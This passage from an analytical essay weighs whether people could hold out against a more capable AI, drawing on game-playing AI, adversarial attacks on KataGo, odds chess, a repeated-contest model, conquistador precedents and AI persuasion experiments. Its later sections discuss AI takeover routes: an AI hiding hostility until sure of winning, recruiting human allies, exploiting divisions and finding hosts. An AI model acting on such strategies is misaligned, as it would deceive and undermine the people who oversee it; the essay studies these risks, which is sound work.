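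It then spent two months on the game's public ladder, running on a laptop. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best of all time 189–67 and the other top-rated human 32–18. The half-second turns also applied to the agent, so it couldn't win by making more moves than the rules allow, although people probably find it harder to use every turn well.

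The agent also seems to keep track of what it can't see. Straka and colleagues found one component of its network that tends to focus on the likely location of the enemy base. After the two armies had met but before the base came into view, this component focused on the correct three-by-three block of cells 32 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess. They don't claim that the agent's moves depend on this component.

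### Ratings and exploitability

Players of different games can't compare scores, but they can compare margins, and the usual way to express a margin is the Elo rating. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, this gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. With K at 10, the value the chess federation FIDE uses for its strongest players, this player gains about 0.9 points for a win and loses about 9.1 for a defeat.

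The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. Ataraxos scored 17 points out of 20 against Niemeijer, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points. The Generals.io results correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 points over the two best humans, though the second figure is based on only 50 games. These are clear leads, but the best human Generals.io player still won about one game in four.

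A rating measures how well a player does on average against the opponents it faces. Exploitability measures how much worse a player does against the opponent best suited to beat its strategy than it would if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, perfect play by both sides yields zero on average. A player who chooses rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each, does worst against someone who always chooses paper. That opponent wins 40 percent of the games and loses 30 percent, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.1 points per game. Choosing all three equally often has an exploitability of zero, but it also gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock. An unexploitable strategy may therefore earn only a mediocre rating in a field of weak players.

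The reverse case matters more for judging AI. Suppose a program always plays opponents rated 400 points below it, and one opponent in a hundred knows a trick that always beats it. The program's average score falls from about 0.91 to 0.90, and its rating drops by about 18 points. Anyone looking at the ratings would hardly notice this weakness.

Exploitability is much harder to measure than a rating. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can compute it exactly for some small games but not for Go. For large games, the practical method is to train an attacker and see how often it wins. The attacker's win rate is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might exist.

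Idealised versions of self-play settle on a strategy that nobody can exploit, which would solve this problem, but a real program faces only the opponents that its own training produces.

### How amateurs' moves beat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an attacker against a frozen copy of it. A weaker program, ELF OpenGo, had already won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The attacker could consult KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply, but it could not see or change the network's internal settings, and it played only legal moves.

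The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another attacker against the improved version.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it so that it has no empty points left. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a level of search that makes it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions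 before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

Under Elo's formula, an attacker that scores 97.3 percent against KataGo would be rated more than 600 points above it. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, while KataGo beats professionals. No single scale of strength can describe all three results.

People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a professional almost unbeatable. Other players used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

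Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness in Ataraxos in 20 games is therefore weak evidence that it has none. The Generals.io agent's record is similarly limited, because it comes from games against people and earlier bots, none of them trained specifically to beat it.

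### The defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo at the same level of search as before.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after more than a year of such training, along with two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won when the defended program examined 65,536 positions before each move.

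| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring-attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three winning attacks were versions of the ring trick. A person sees little difference between the versions and can easily find the correct reply, but a program that had learned to stop one version often missed the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This trick beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 percent of games at a lower level of search, but worked less well as search increased.

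The defences did help. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Defending against one known attack also took little computing power. But attackers could adapt, and the attacker behind the 42 percent in the table used only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the defended program.

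Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a new type of network didn't remove it. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or using methods like DeepNash's that aim for an unexploitable strategy. The newest KataGo version in their study dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions would withstand attacks.

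The Go attacks weaken the case for assuming that people can't beat an AI that normally beats them at a game. But people needed another AI to find the attacks, and that AI needed unlimited practice against a fixed copy of its target. A rival's model would be much harder to study if the rival kept it private and changed it often.

### Chess players who joined the machines

Chess players began to work with programs, called engines, soon after losing to them. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult an engine, and drew 3–3. A month earlier, without engines, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. At that time, teams of humans and engines could beat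 even the strongest engines playing alone.

The people in these teams compared the suggestions of different engines, decided which lines should get more computing time, and overruled an engine in positions they knew it evaluated poorly, such as blocked ones where the winning plan took many moves. Engines then got better at these tasks. No single match marks the change, but by the late 2010s a person who overruled a top engine was more likely to choose a worse move than a better one. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw.

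This is a warning for premise 4, because people's own AI tools are one thing that might make up for an AI's greater skill. A human partner helps an AI only while they can recognise some of its mistakes. Go programs kept making such mistakes long after they became superhuman. A person who knew about the ring attack could have watched KataGo play and stepped in before it lost its stones, and the team would have been stronger against that attacker than KataGo alone.

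### What games leave out

The Stratego researchers hope their methods will help people with business negotiations and cybersecurity, which also involve hidden information, as Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. A Stratego player doesn't know which enemy piece is the general, but both players know the full list of pieces and what each can do. A company facing a takeover, by contrast, may not know what the buyer can do, and either side can go to court or persuade a regulator to change the rules partway through.

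The players and their aims are also known in advance. A game of Stratego has the same two players throughout, and each knows the other wants to win. In politics or war, a party may not know who its opponents are until they act, and their aims may be as hard to discover as their plans.

All the victories over champions described above came in two-sided zero-sum games. In these games, a player with an unexploitable strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, if both sides play each starting position equally often. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, or when interests partly coincide, because others can form alliances or refuse to cooperate. A system with Ataraxos's design also learned Hanabi, a card game in which all the players want the same result, but most real dealings mix shared and opposed interests. Straka and colleagues built team and free-for-all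 versions of Generals.io into their simulator but left training AI to play them for later work.

AI systems can also practice games quickly in exact simulations, which isn't possible with elections or wars. A government in a real crisis cannot undo a move and replay the situation. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 games from the public ladder, and it matched the real game on every cell at every turn. At its fastest, it simulates more than 40 million turns per second on one GPU, enough for tens of thousands of complete games.

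## When a weaker player can still hold out

Human champions lost to programs in games where both sides started level and neither could play perfectly. A much weaker player can often draw or even win if either condition changes. This matters for premise 2, the claim that greater skill brings better outcomes.

### Ceilings and safe strategies

A limit on how well a game can be played protects a weaker player only if they can reach that limit. Even a child can do so in tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), where perfect play guarantees at least a draw. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play too, but nobody can play it perfectly, so this doesn't help a person facing a strong engine.

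In some games, a weaker player can get an even result by acting at random. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. Anna wins a penny if the coins match, and Ben wins a penny if they differ. Anna's payoffs are:

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Anna shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Suppose Anna shows heads with probability p and Ben shows heads with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Anna's average gain per round is the first probability minus the second, which simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If Anna tosses her coin, p is one half, so the first bracket is zero and she breaks even on average whatever Ben does, even if he has a supercomputer and perfect records of her past play. But if she shows heads 60 percent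 of the time, Ben can win an average of 0.2 pennies a round by always showing tails.

As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who sticks to the safe mix of moves gains nothing from facing a predictable opponent. But *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, points out that a player who departs from that mix to exploit an opponent's habits becomes exploitable too.

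Real contests seldom offer a strategy this safe, partly because the stakes are rarely symmetrical. Suppose a company has one guard and two warehouses, with goods worth $3 million in one and $1 million in the other. A thief will empty whichever warehouse he chooses unless the guard is there. If the guard is at the larger warehouse with probability p, the company loses an average of 3(1 − p) million dollars when the thief goes there and p million when he goes to the smaller one. These losses are equal when p is three quarters. The company still loses money with this strategy, but its average loss is limited to $750,000 however clever the thief is.

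The calculation also assumes that the company knows everything the thief might do. A cleverer thief may bribe the guard or rob the delivery lorry, and then the mix is no longer safe. Much of what people call strategic skill is finding options that the other side did not consider. Safe strategies therefore work best where someone enforces a short list of moves. For example, if a tax office chooses returns to audit by lottery, taxpayers cannot predict which ones it will pick.

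### Chess with missing pieces

A head start can also make up for a lack of skill. Chess players have long used material odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used such odds to test how far resources can replace intelligence. The blogger, rated about 1100, played Stockfish, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. In an even game, Elo's formula would give titotal one chance in 1.3 million.

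When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Counting a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, titotal started with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the score was 27 against 18. The lead had grown from 30 percent to 50 percent, and Stockfish had far fewer pieces left for setting traps. When Stockfish instead started without both bishops, it won about half the games.

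Playing without a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed roughly 30 more games to win one. A rook is worth nearly as much as two bishops, but it starts in the corner and usually joins the fight late. By the time titotal's extra rook was in play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material. A resource is worth much less than its nominal value if its owner cannot use it in time.

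A weaker player also needs some skill to use extra resources. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points for an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose the advantage.

titotal concluded that for any intelligence there is some lack of resources that it cannot overcome. That is surely right, since not even a perfect player could win with a bare king. But the experiment overestimated how well a queen protects a weak player, because nobody had built Stockfish to play without one.

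### Engines trained to play from behind

An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so this method gives it little basis for choosing a position that is difficult for its opponent over a simple one. Its neural network may also have been trained on few such positions. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that ordinary networks played especially badly without a bishop because they evaluated positions as if the bishop were still there.

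Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine built on the methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its developers first added a setting named contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they then trained a network on games at knight odds against a program that imitated strong human play. The resulting engine avoids exchanges, closes the position and steers into unfamiliar positions where people tend to make mistakes.

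A later change concerned the search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, observed that ordinary search can make an engine worse at odds chess if it goes on too long, because the engine finds the refutation of its own traps and gives them up. Joshi's method explores the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits and then freezes how often the search tries each one. From then on, the simulated opponent goes on making the mistakes that a shallow look would produce, while the engine examines its own moves more deeply. At queen odds against one fixed opponent, the two methods won the following shares of games:

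| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, 25 times as much computing lowered the win rate by ten percentage points. More computing helped only when the program had a reasonable model of the opponent's errors. But Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thinks the engine's occasional one-move blunders come from assuming its opponent will play weakly, and that it has to assume this to win without a queen.

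Chess engines have become much stronger at knight odds, where the engine starts without one of its knights. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) reports that grandmasters beat the engine Komodo in each of four knight-odds matches from 2020 to 2022, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move. Komodo scored 8 points from 27 games. Marcogio9 reports that in an unofficial 2024 match at the same odds and time limit, Leela's new network scored 15 points from 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

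### The rating people need to break even

The table gives Leela's results against strong players. The first three matches come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and a forum discussion of the third match, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The forum discussion also gives the queen-odds count. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* gives the knight-odds games of Nakamura, then world number two, and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the rook-odds games. The other two rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

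| Opponent | Leela's missing piece | Time limit | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 (ordinary network) | Knight | Blitz | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Blitz | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
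| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Players in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess on Lichess | Queen | 1 minute | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so the first two rows roughly compare the ordinary network with the special one. Benjamin, a former American champion whose rating had fallen below both of theirs, won his match with an hour on the clock.

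Extra time helps the weaker player more than the engine, because a player with an extra piece is already winning and mainly has to avoid mistakes. The person can use a few more minutes to check for traps, while the engine can do little more than set them. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero puts the gap at about 600 points, somewhat more than the roughly 500 points that people's play usually improves by with the longer time limit.

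To break even in slow games, a person needs a rating of about 2400 at rook odds, the level of an international master, and 2600 at knight odds, the level of a strong grandmaster, according to Leela Chess Zero's estimates. The best figures for queen odds are from blitz. Kaufman cites a survey of games from March and April 2025 in which people broke even at a Lichess rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black. Lichess ratings run well above FIDE ratings, but both figures are still far above an ordinary club player's rating.

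The Jerusalem games are the best evidence, even though only 31 were at rook odds. Prize money made the players try hard, and supervision ruled out secret computer help. Their FIDE ratings averaged 2166, but most were between 12 and 23 years old, so they may have been better than their ratings. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 of them at once. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 percent on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's, while some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent.

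Games that anyone can join online are less reliable evidence, although there are far more of them. By December 2025, the Leela odds bots on Lichess had played just over a million, including 697,911 at queen odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* charts a sample of games at other odds and suggests that they may make the engine look stronger than it is. People who keep winning get bored or choose a smaller head start, while those who lose keep playing. Leela moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace and play worse. The games are also unrated, so people may resign early. In one chart, a single user with more than a thousand games distorted the result for a rating band.

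Prize contests attract better players but tend to use short time limits. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a March 2026 contest in which Leela played without a queen against titled players who gave up only a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, in which each side had three minutes plus one second a move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 points to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that such fast games prove little because people blunder too easily. Kaufman, who offered the prize, accepted that the engine's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games, but answered that secret computer help is harder to detect in them.

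Practice also helped the people in these games. At rook odds, titotal needed about 50 attempts to win once, and a strong player who commented on the Lichess data took about 70 games to get above 50 percent at queen odds. Nobody in a real conflict with a hostile AI could count on 50 practice games.

Even so, it seems almost anyone can win if the opponent's handicap is large enough. Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat the odds-trained engine within about ten tries when it started without its bishops and knights. The head start a person needs depends on how well the opponent exploits mistakes, and chess engines got much better at this between 2022 and 2025. Any estimate of how large a lead in resources would protect people from AI could go out of date just as quickly.

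### A model of repeated contests

Every chess game starts from the same position, but in business or war the winner can use the gains from one contest in the next, so a small advantage in skill can build up.

Suppose an AI and a group of people make a series of bets of one unit each. The AI wins each bet with probability 0.55, and they play until one side has everything. There are 40 units in all. Let f(x) be the AI's chance of ending with all 40 when it holds x. After the next bet it will hold either one more or one fewer, so

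f(x) = 0.55 f(x + 1) + 0.45 f(x − 1).

Rearranging this gives

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (0.45/0.55) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)].

Each extra unit therefore adds 9/11 as much to the AI's chance as the unit before it. The chance is 0 with no units and 1 with all 40. Adding up the steps and scaling the total to 1 gives

f(x) = (1 − (9/11)^x) / (1 − (9/11)^40).

If the AI starts with 10 units against 30, it takes everything with probability 0.866/0.9997, or about 87 percent. If it starts with 2 against 38, the probability is 0.331/0.9997, or about 33 percent. With no advantage in skill, its chances would be 25 percent and 5 percent, the same as its share of the units.

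The denominator is almost exactly 1 and stays there however rich the people are. If they started with 3,000 units instead of 30, the AI's chance from 10 units would still be about 87 percent, because its greatest danger is an early run of bad luck that wipes out its small stake. But the game would last about 26,000 bets on average, instead of about 250. In this model, a larger head start delays the people's loss but barely makes it less likely.

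These results assume, among other things, that the advantage is fixed, but people may learn from defeats, or the AI may improve. Resources can also affect who wins each contest, as an extra rook does in chess. The last row of the table assumes that the AI is the weaker side in each bet while it holds fewer than 10 units, and the stronger side otherwise.

| AI's chance of winning each bet | Starts with 10 of 40 | Starts with 2 of 40 |
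|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 55% | 87% | 33% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 45% below 10 units, 55% from 10 upwards | 51% | 4% |

A head start protects people much better if it makes each contest easier to win than if it only gives them more to lose. With 2 units, the AI's chance of winning falls from 33 percent to 4 percent.

The size of the bets matters too. If the AI has 10 units and stakes everything each time, it needs two wins in a row to reach 40, a chance of 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 percent. The more skilled side's advantage builds up over many small contests, so the less skilled side does better with a few large ones, though people would then be risking a great deal on each.

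The model's least realistic assumption is that people have to keep betting. Anyone holding 30 of the 40 units in a losing game should stop playing. People can turn down a negotiation, a wager or a merger, but not a burglary or an invasion. The model also leaves out the many dealings that benefit both sides. It applies best to conflicts that people cannot avoid and that recur often. A run of 250 bets takes about a year at one bet per trading day, but a thousand years at one per four-year election cycle.

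### People's head start

People now control nearly all the land, factories, armies and courts, while an AI system can use only what someone gives it or what it manages to take. Factories and armies make the next contest easier to win, like extra pieces in chess. The law lets people refuse or cancel contests. A court can void a contract obtained by fraud, and a bank can freeze an account after a suspicious transfer, so an AI that outwitted a finance director might still fail to keep the money.

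Unlike a chess player, an AI also depends on its possible opponents, because people make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its cooling systems. titotal imagines people discovering a rogue AI early and turning the world's militaries against it while it still needs this support. In that situation, titotal writes, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm".

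A reader replied that a hostile superintelligence would give no sign of a fight until it was sure of winning. If so, people's armies would be like titotal's rook in the corner, powerful but out of play until late in the game. People's safety would then depend on whether they could detect such an AI, which is itself a contest of skill. But an AI that must look harmless cannot openly buy weapons or build power stations, though it could still get some things through people it recruits, as Karnofsky suggests.

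Dependence on people's labour gives them power only if they can withhold that labour together. An electricity company achieves little by refusing to supply a data centre if another company will supply it. Adding up everything people own treats them as a single player, but they have seldom acted together.

### The conquistadors

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show how a small, skilled force can exploit such divisions. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses them as a precedent for an AI takeover in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*.

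Hernán Cortés led an illegal expedition into the Aztec empire and took its emperor captive. When a second Spanish force landed on the coast, he left 200 men to guard the emperor, defeated the newcomers and added the survivors to his army. In 1520, the people of the capital rose against the Spaniards and besieged them in the palace. The Spaniards murdered the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses. They sheltered in Tlaxcala, a city already considering revolt, and formed an alliance there.

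According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault in May 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up about 1% of Cortés's side. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

The group's objection about epidemics has some force. Smallpox killed huge numbers during the war in Mexico, and an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. But Cortés had seized the emperor before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and the disease killed his allies too. Around the same time, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with small forces, although people there had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. However, he took ports and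 sea routes rather than inland empires. Small forces could evidently win footholds without an epidemic, but there was an epidemic in both cases where they brought down an empire.

The objection about local allies is stronger. The Tlaxcalans and others fought for their own reasons and supplied most of the army, so the conquest isn't an example of skill defeating overwhelming numbers. But as one member of the group pointed out, an AI could recruit allies too, and the Spaniards' skill lay partly in persuading one group to fight another. In the betting model, recruiting allies is like starting with 2 units and borrowing 20 from people who think they are using the borrower.

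The alliance was also where Cortés could most easily have failed. If Tlaxcala had turned the Spaniards away after they fled the capital, the Spaniards would probably have died. An AI that had lost its servers would likewise need people willing to host it. Those people would have a warning that the Tlaxcalans lacked, because writers have been describing this danger for decades.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the Spanish force that Cortés defeated on the coast, led his own expedition to Florida in 1528. He marched inland with about 300 men, who had much the same weapons and horses as Cortés's men, but only four members of the expedition reached Mexico alive.

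## Persuasion and negotiation

Cortés got most of his army by persuading people to join him. An AI without soldiers or factories would also depend on what it could get people to do. Carlsmith lists persuasion among the tasks that bring power. Persuasion is easier to test than war or politics, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can arrange thousands of them.

### AI against expert persuaders

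Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people much better at persuasion than average. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI, and nobody told the participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the change in ratings compared with that group.

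The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by giving information. They competed against four groups of people. The first were ordinary workers from an online survey platform. The second were the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third were competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international championship and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals that everyone argued about. The fourth were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The top four in every group except the ordinary workers won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned about £8 extra per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with the AI.

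| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

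In the first two experiments, even the best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. First, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily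 be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the first experiment. (The 4.6 in the table combines several experiments.)

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI replied in under a second with 294 words. In the second test, the researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

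The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

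Writing more also brought sharply diminishing returns. The full-speed AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, the slowed one 350 and the coached debaters 280 (average message length multiplied by average number of messages). The full-speed AI wrote more than five times as much as its slowed version for a gain of about four points.

The AI's lead therefore comes mostly from quantity, and a messaging service could remove much of that lead by limiting the length and speed of messages. But even when slowed, the AI was as persuasive as coached champions, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once.

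### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act may require different methods. Five of the same researchers had compared the two in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes didn't predict the effect on behaviour. In a follow-up study, giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition.

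The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations. It used 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The experiment did not include a slowed-down AI, so it doesn't show whether the amount of text the AI wrote also explains this lead. The canvassers also had to type, although they normally do their job by talking.

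*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose, with money at stake, between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. An AI chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who were paid for succeeding, had significantly less influence. The chatbot was just as effective when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice, so disclosing a conflict of interest may protect people very little.

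Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. In these experiments, one conversation did not give the AI lasting control over anyone. A campaign that talked to people every week might have a longer-lasting effect, but the experiments did not test this.

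The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. Outside a study, most people would not give a stranger 14 minutes to change their mind about a policy. They might listen much longer to a friend or a doctor, but the human persuaders had no such relationship with the participants.

### Persuasion by voice

An AI loses much of its throughput advantage when it speaks, because nobody can follow 294 words a second. If the test with the slowed-down AI is a good guide, AI systems should perform about as well as skilled people on the telephone.

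Early AI callers were well below that level. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. A month after the due date, borrowers called only by the AI had repaid 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than those called by people. In a separate randomised trial, borrowers who answered a call from the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and broke their promises more often.

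The lender was still upgrading that system in 2021, before the current kind of chatbot existed, so the trial provides little evidence of what AI callers can do now. The finding about promises may remain true for longer. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. They also cite an older trial in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did, but sold 80 percent less when they began by saying they were AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling written messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

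More recent evidence fits the prediction that AI and humans are about equally persuasive. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. The AI callers did about as well as human scammers, according to a post on the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. People who often used AI were no better than others at recognising an AI voice. But the participants were judging calls to someone else, and people whose own savings are at risk may be more careful or more frightened.

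AI voices have also become good enough for ordinary office work. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment in which job applicants interviewed by an AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, and those hired were no less productive. Interviewing depends on getting people to talk, though it isn't a contest, and the AI interviews drew out more of the information recruiters needed.

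### Does intelligence help with manipulation?

In 2022 Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubted that greater intelligence helps much in social manipulation. If they were right, a more intelligent AI would be hardly any better at manipulating people, and premise 2 would fail in one of the domains that matter most.

The experiments support part of this doubt. Once the AI had to write at human speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so there is no sign that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did. Persuaders in the same group also differed little, typically by about 0.7 points according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Flattery didn't help either. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI was agreeable in nearly every conversation, which affected how people experienced it but had no connection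 with whether they changed their minds.

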